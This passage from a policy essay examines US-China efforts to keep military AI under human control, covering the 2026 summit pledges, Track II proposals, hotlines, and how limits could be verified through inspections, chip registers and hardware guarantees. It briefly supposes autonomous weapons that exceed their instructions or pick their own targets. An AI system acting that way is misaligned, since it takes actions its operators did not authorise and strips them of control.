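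In its vaguer account, China said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control". Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy reported in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The leaders' understanding resembled the 1963 decision to install a hotline, but it had no equivalent of the technical annex that specified the cable routes.

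The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, and their public remarks pointed in different directions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from the same interview:

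- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved"

These are different promises. If a general ordered an operation and a drone then chose its own targets, that would break the first promise but keep the third. "Involved" is weaker than "in control", since a person who starts a machine and walks away was involved but not in control. Bessent described the agreement in an interview, and AsiaOne's report of the interview mentions no written text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

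A promise announced in an interview can still matter. Chinese officials could have contradicted Bessent, and American commanders now know their government's stated policy. But unless the two governments have agreed on a text, each could choose the version of the promise that suited it if a drone sank a ship next year. Other American actions that week made the summit less reassuring. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and afterwards Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The restrictions may be justified, but a Chinese official would not see them as part of an Osgood-style series of friendly steps. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

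### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Experts in unofficial talks have gone into more detail than their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Diplomats call such meetings Track II because the participants do not speak for their governments but often know the people who do. In September 2026 Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang published two proposals from these talks, one American and one Chinese, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

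Sisson and Jiang would both keep machines from starting attacks on nuclear command systems, the rule discussed earlier. According to AsiaOne, Sisson's reason is that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and wants a military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use the hotline to report that an operation had been accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

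Sisson's earlier essay explains where such measures would help by dividing a crisis caused by military AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Suppose software on an American surveillance drone misreads a radio signal as a threat (initiation). The drone jams the source (action), which turns out to be a Chinese radar that also detects missiles. China loses part of its warning system (effect) and must decide whether to shoot down the drone, put its forces on alert or wait (response). Better testing might have caught the error, and a rule requiring human approval might have prevented the jamming, but once the radar is jammed, only communication and restraint can help.

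Deciding which dangers to deal with first is harder. Sisson considers ranking them by probability multiplied by seriousness, by the number of ways each could happen, or by how soon the technology will be ready. She acknowledges there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant, would start with systems close to deployment and keep watching the rest. This is practical, though he notes that a technology thought to be immature may suddenly come into use. Xiao Qian, another Chinese participant, wants the two countries to define red lines that both recognise.

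Several of Kahl's suggestions resemble the 1972 naval agreement. He would require a person to authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime, for example when a fighter intercepts a patrol aircraft. Both governments would also promise not to use AI to fake each other's official messages, and would agree on ways to confirm that a text or voice is genuine, since a forged voice could make a hotline dangerous. He also proposes adding to the Biden-Xi statement a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command. This promise is broader than Sisson's rule, which would still let a human order such an attack.

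Neither government has publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals. China has given responsibility for AI to its foreign ministry's arms control department, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share that responsibility. An American officer who received a Chinese message about an AI incident might therefore have to work out who should answer it.

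### Objections and replies

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A hotline seems useless for incidents that unfold in minutes if one side will not answer it.

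Whether a hotline works depends on who is calling. In 2023 Washington wanted an explanation from Beijing, and answering would have meant an embarrassing conversation for Beijing. If an American drone malfunctioned, the United States would want to explain itself, and China would only have to read the message. A written channel suits this case better than a telephone. The two governments could also agree in advance that duty officers may confirm receipt and pass on basic facts, such as a drone's position, without waiting for political approval. They should practise this in quiet periods, as American and Soviet operators did by testing their teleprinters every hour.

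A harder problem is that an attacker would also say it was an accident, so the message is not credible unless the sender also does something an attacker would be reluctant to do. The sender could ground all drones of the same type, pull its ships back or hand over part of the system's error log. Each of these would hamper a real attack or expose a false story. Sun recommends that armed forces keep detailed records of AI failures, which would make such disclosures quicker.

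Machines may also act too fast for these measures to work. The American think tank CNAS (2021) notes that Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans of "hyperwar", a pace of combat that humans cannot follow. A hotline cannot interrupt two programs that trade cyberattacks within seconds. It can help afterwards, when people decide whether to answer with missiles, provided the programs have not already disabled it. The software itself needs limits for the first few seconds, such as a rule that it stops after one response and waits for a person.

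Critics also point out that none of these arrangements has any means of enforcement. Lonergan accepts this, which is why she does not count them as arms control. The naval agreement worked without penalties because both navies wanted to avoid collisions and could see each other's behaviour. Notice of drone exercises and rules for encounters at sea could work in the same way. But rivals cannot see what happens inside a command bunker, so a government that expected to gain from breaking a promise about it would have little to fear. Without the kind of checking described in the next section, such promises should count only as statements of intent.

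The objection about undefined terms is partly right. Vague language helped Washington and Beijing agree, but in a crisis each could honestly believe that the other had broken its word. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have tried to prevent this by writing parallel glossaries. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives the American definitions, and Chinese experts prepared their own, so that each side can see what the other means. The glossaries show where the two sides lack a common definition, though they do not supply one. Sun adds that agreed terms are not enough, because in many systems a human only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

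Supporters of deterrence also worry that a promise of human control would slow down whichever side kept it. The delay matters little for nuclear launch if a country's weapons can survive an attack. But if a hundred drones are attacking a ship, waiting for a person to approve each shot could mean losing the ship, and no navy would keep that promise for long. Both countries are therefore most likely to break Bessent's broadest version, which covers any military decision. A narrower promise covering nuclear use, attacks on nuclear command and the first shot in a peacetime encounter would restrict them much less, and each government would have its own reasons to keep it.

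## Checking limits on AI without exposing secrets

A government that promised to limit its most advanced AI might gain a great deal by cheating, whereas a navy loses little by keeping a rule against collisions. Limits on AI therefore depend on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that states could agree on rules for AI and still find the agreement infeasible because they had no way to verify compliance. Good verification also reduces the trust needed for an agreement, because a government that learns of cheating early can respond.

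### Why arms control is rare

Rivals could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limit their forces, yet they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is that inspections can reveal other military secrets. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. The paper finds the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could end its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

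An agreement has to let each side see enough to catch the other cheating, but not so much that it learns how to win a war or an arms race. If the inspecting state needs to see more than the inspected state can safely show, no agreement is possible, however much money it would save them both.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid the programmes and protected him. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Their suspicion had some basis, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. But Coe and Vaynman think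 that inspections that did not endanger Saddam could have prevented the war.

Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies and reporters could see it. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused them, partly because inspectors would have shown its allies the "bareness of the cupboard". Cold War governments also mostly limited weapons they could count from outside. Talks on freezing strategic forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved.

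Two assumptions in Coe and Vaynman's model may not hold for AI. The first is that a cheater makes only modest progress between observations, but a single training run might produce a large jump in ability. The second is that monitoring never raises a false alarm, but an ordinary commercial project can look like a bid for dominance. Both problems would make an inspecting state want more information.

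Governments also tend to start late. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) attributes this partly to poor foresight about what a new technology will do and partly to secrecy. States keep new technology secret so that others cannot copy it, which makes it hard to judge who is ahead. By the time the leading state discovers that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Canfil concludes that early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted leading state that suspects its lead will be short. If he is right, American confidence in a long lead over China is an obstacle to early talks on verification.

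### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. According to *Towards a Test Ban*, a Harvard Crimson article from that March, the American government believed the Soviet Union could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons. Washington had reduced its demand to ten inspections a year and then to seven. Khrushchev offered three and said any more would amount to spying.

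The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* shows that the two sides had also misunderstood each other. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, remembered telling a Soviet official that Washington might accept eight to ten inspections. They had spoken informally, without an interpreter, and the Soviet side believed he had said two to four. In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three, and the treaty signed in August did not cover underground tests.

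If each inspection independently had a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation, the four extra inspections would have raised the chance of catching it in a year from 49 per cent (1 − 0.8^3) to 79 per cent (1 − 0.8^7). But a useful series of tests might take more than a year, and three inspections a year would have a 74 per cent chance of catching a violation that continued for two years (1 − 0.8^6).

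Cheating does not have to be certain to fail, only unattractive. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected and L what it loses if the other side catches it, both compared with keeping the agreement. A calculating state complies if the chance of detection is greater than

G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, deterrence requires that detection be more likely than not. The table shows how large a gain each number of inspections could deter.

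| Inspections | Chance of catching a violation | Largest gain deterred, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 0.95 |
| 7 | 79% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 89% | 8.3 |
| 20 | 99% | 86 |

A few secret tests would have improved Soviet warheads without letting Moscow win a war, while exposure would have freed the United States to resume testing. If the gain was half the loss, any chance of detection above 33 per cent would have been enough to deter cheating, and Khrushchev's three inspections would have provided that. Coe and Vaynman similarly conclude, more generally, that detection never has to be perfect, because a state that cheats risks losing the benefits of the agreement.

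The 20 per cent figure is invented, and no expert could have given the negotiators a reliable one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Opponents of the ban pointed out that it was physically possible to muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, so each side could choose the assumptions that suited its case. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, expects the same argument over any limit on AI.

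The stakes in AI could be much higher. If secretly building superintelligence were worth 50 times what a cheater would lose by getting caught, detection would have to be more than 98 per cent likely to deter cheating. Early detection reduces the gain, because the other side can respond before the cheater has finished. Daley notes that a system gives no warning if it discovers a forbidden training run only after someone has finished training the model and copied it.

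### What inspectors could see

**Large training runs** are the usual starting point for checking limits on AI. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 32,000 chips would need 90 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Satellites can find a building large enough to hold that many chips, along with its power supply, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. To find that out, inspectors would need the operator's records of which chips worked together and for how long.

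Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor them. This would give each side warning of the other's runs without limiting them. He thinks the agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, because a country that was ahead and expected to stay there would have no reason to take part.

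The records could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how a company organises its most valuable process. Even a series of statements confirming only that each run stayed below the limit could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could also store the data and study it later with better AI. Daley sees a vicious circle in which a state that fears such leaks restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and critics of the agreement then demand more access.

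Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, the conditions under which verification has worked before. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how such features affect arms control. A missile silo has an obvious purpose and stays in one place, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centres between the two, because they are large and visible but can serve retailers, scientists and intelligence agencies at the same time. Daley's description fits the industry in 2026 better than Katzke and Futerman's, though theirs could become accurate if governments moved the most advanced work to dedicated sites.

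**Chips and data centres** are easier to count than to inspect. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track these chips from factory to data centre and compare the totals with power use and satellite images. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, likens this to tracking uranium and plutonium, but adds that AI, once developed, is much easier to replicate than a nuclear weapon.

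A full register of chips would reveal a country's total computing power and how much of it the armed forces use. It would also give a rival a list of targets for sabotage. The added danger is modest for the largest sites, which satellites can find anyway, but greater for smaller military sites.

Limits on **deployed military models** are much harder to check. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart with a neutron detector that did not reveal the permitted missile's technical details. No comparable instrument exists for AI, and Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for looking inside a model are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

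Inspectors could watch a model perform in agreed tests and record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes whenever the software does. They could later check that a few randomly chosen drones had the same fingerprint. But the owner could install a different version the next day, and a rival that had watched enough tests might learn how to fool the model in battle. Limits on range or bans on particular uses would be more practical. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that a total ban on military AI is unworkable but that states could prohibit some applications if they were clear about which ones.

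**The absence of AI from a launch system** is the hardest of these to prove. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the uneven burden of proving negative claims among the main challenges of verification. A state can show that it has a manual launch key by producing one, but to show that no AI influences the launch, it would have to let inspectors examine every computer between the satellites and the missiles. The inspectors would then learn how to block a retaliatory order, so no nuclear power is likely to agree.

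Inspectors could more easily confirm that a human step exists. They might watch a crew turn keys by hand and check that no electronic signal can replace that step. The test could use one launcher, chosen at random from those the owner is about to retire. This test would protect the most sensitive links, but it would not show whether the officers' warning came from a faulty model or whether newer equipment works the same way.

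A government with a secure second strike gains little from letting a machine launch its missiles. If the gain is a twentieth of the loss from exposure, a 5 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, and a defector or an intercepted message might provide that chance. A government that expects to lose its weapons within minutes is much more tempted to cheat. Helping a rival protect its forces may therefore do more than inspections to keep machines out of its launch decisions.

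### Guarantees built into chips

Engineers hope to ease the trade-off by making computer hardware answer an inspector's question and reveal nothing else. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out one such scheme. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree on a design for a small security chip, called a guarantee processor, and for a tamper-resistant casing that holds it together with the AI chip.
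2. Representatives of each side watch the factories. Independent laboratories test the devices and take a random sample apart.
3. An international body registers the chips, the factories and the data centres.
4. As the AI chip works, the guarantee processor produces statements that outsiders can verify, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed size. Cryptography can let outsiders check a statement without seeing the training process.
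5. If someone tampers with the device, it disables itself.
6. Intelligence agencies look for secret factories and hidden stocks of ordinary chips.

Random samples are good at exposing large-scale cheating. If inspectors take apart one device in every 1,000, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices. The chance is above 99.9 per cent if 10,000 devices have been altered, but only about 10 per cent if 100 have. A secret project to train a leading model would need thousands of altered chips, so it would run a serious risk of being caught, but a thief trying only to copy a finished model out of the system might need to alter just one.

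The two sides would also have to trust the design. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and China would reasonably fear something similar in an American guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. Both sides would still have to trust the casing around the part that compares the outputs, so each might build its own casing, one inside the other.

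No such system exists yet. Companies sell security modules, and open-source projects have developed some suitable components, but commercial products are mostly designed to resist attackers less determined than a foreign intelligence service. Aarne and Petrie think governments could introduce a basic version fairly quickly and make it highly secure given enough time. Chips already installed would need some other form of monitoring.

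Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without making states or companies expose their secrets. The aim is reasonable, but there is still little evidence that the tools can achieve it. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says that whether such methods would withstand a hostile state "remains conjecture". Governments could use early versions of these tools to confirm facts they would not mind revealing, and wait to rely on them for anything that could decide a war.

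### When models need less computing

These methods all work best if dangerous AI requires an enormous amount of computing. In December 2026 Anthropic released figures that weaken this assumption. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), presents the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports a separate social media post from almost the same time by Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders often overestimate the computing these models need.

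An agreement that covered only runs above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may be among those above that threshold. He guessed that recent improvements in training make the same amount of computing power about three times as effective. Another reader concluded that secret projects would be easier than people had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

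If the computing power needed to train a given model fell threefold every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips 90 days to train today would take about 1,200 chips the same time in three years. A site of that size is much harder to find, so cheating would be easier. Governments could lower the threshold for inspection, but then inspectors would have to visit many more ordinary companies and would learn many more secrets.

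Monitoring computing would still be useful for several years, because a rival trying to surpass the best existing models would probably want as many chips as it could get. It would be much less useful for preventing anyone from having an ability that already exists. The computing used to run models also matters because, as Daley points out, letting a finished model reason for longer can give it new abilities without another training run.

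Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Such limits would adjust automatically for better training methods. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Rival states would face another difficulty, because inspectors can measure only the models they know about. Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the last was well ahead of its best public model. A rival judging Anthropic's progress by its public releases would have underestimated it.

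### Which nuclear lessons carry over

Some analysts doubt that nuclear arms control has much to teach about AI. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability, and the contest as one between industrial bases. It also argues that China, which is behind, would gain by slowing everyone else down. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects artificial general intelligence to develop more like earlier information technologies than like the bomb. Ownership also differs. Governments built the nuclear weapons they later limited, whereas Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, observe that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can write rules.

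These are strong arguments against copying a nuclear treaty, but weaker ones against studying it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many use it in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. For instance, it is useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. McNamara likewise thinks that some parallels with arms control are valuable for AI, such as reciprocal steps to reduce risk, while others are irrelevant.

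In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see an AI agreement that froze the present distribution of chips the same way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Washington and Beijing do not yet have an equally clear shared interest in AI, although keeping powerful models away from terrorists might be one.

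The trade-off between openness and security also carries over, because it depends on rivalry rather than on any particular technology. The idea of a fixed object that inspectors can recognise for decades carries over least well. An SS-20 missile remained the same weapon, but an update can change what a military model does, and better algorithms can make a limit on computing obsolete within a few years. An AI agreement would therefore need regular revision, which would give each government repeated chances to renegotiate or leave.

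Biological weapons may be a closer precedent. AMC Insights (2026) warns that limits on military AI could end up like the Biological Weapons Convention, with signed treaties, voluntary reports and no verification. It prefers the process that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, in which states set a deadline and allowed voting so no country had a veto. That approach can establish a norm quickly, but the United States, China and Russia stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty. An AI agreement without them would do little to reduce the dangers between them.

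Political openings for stricter agreements may be brief. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals who expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification. Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections fits this pattern. If verification methods are not ready when an opening comes, governments may have to settle for another pledge. Daley therefore wants laboratories, chip makers and government agencies to start joint tests now, perhaps unofficially, to learn what each method detects and what secrets it exposes. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban.
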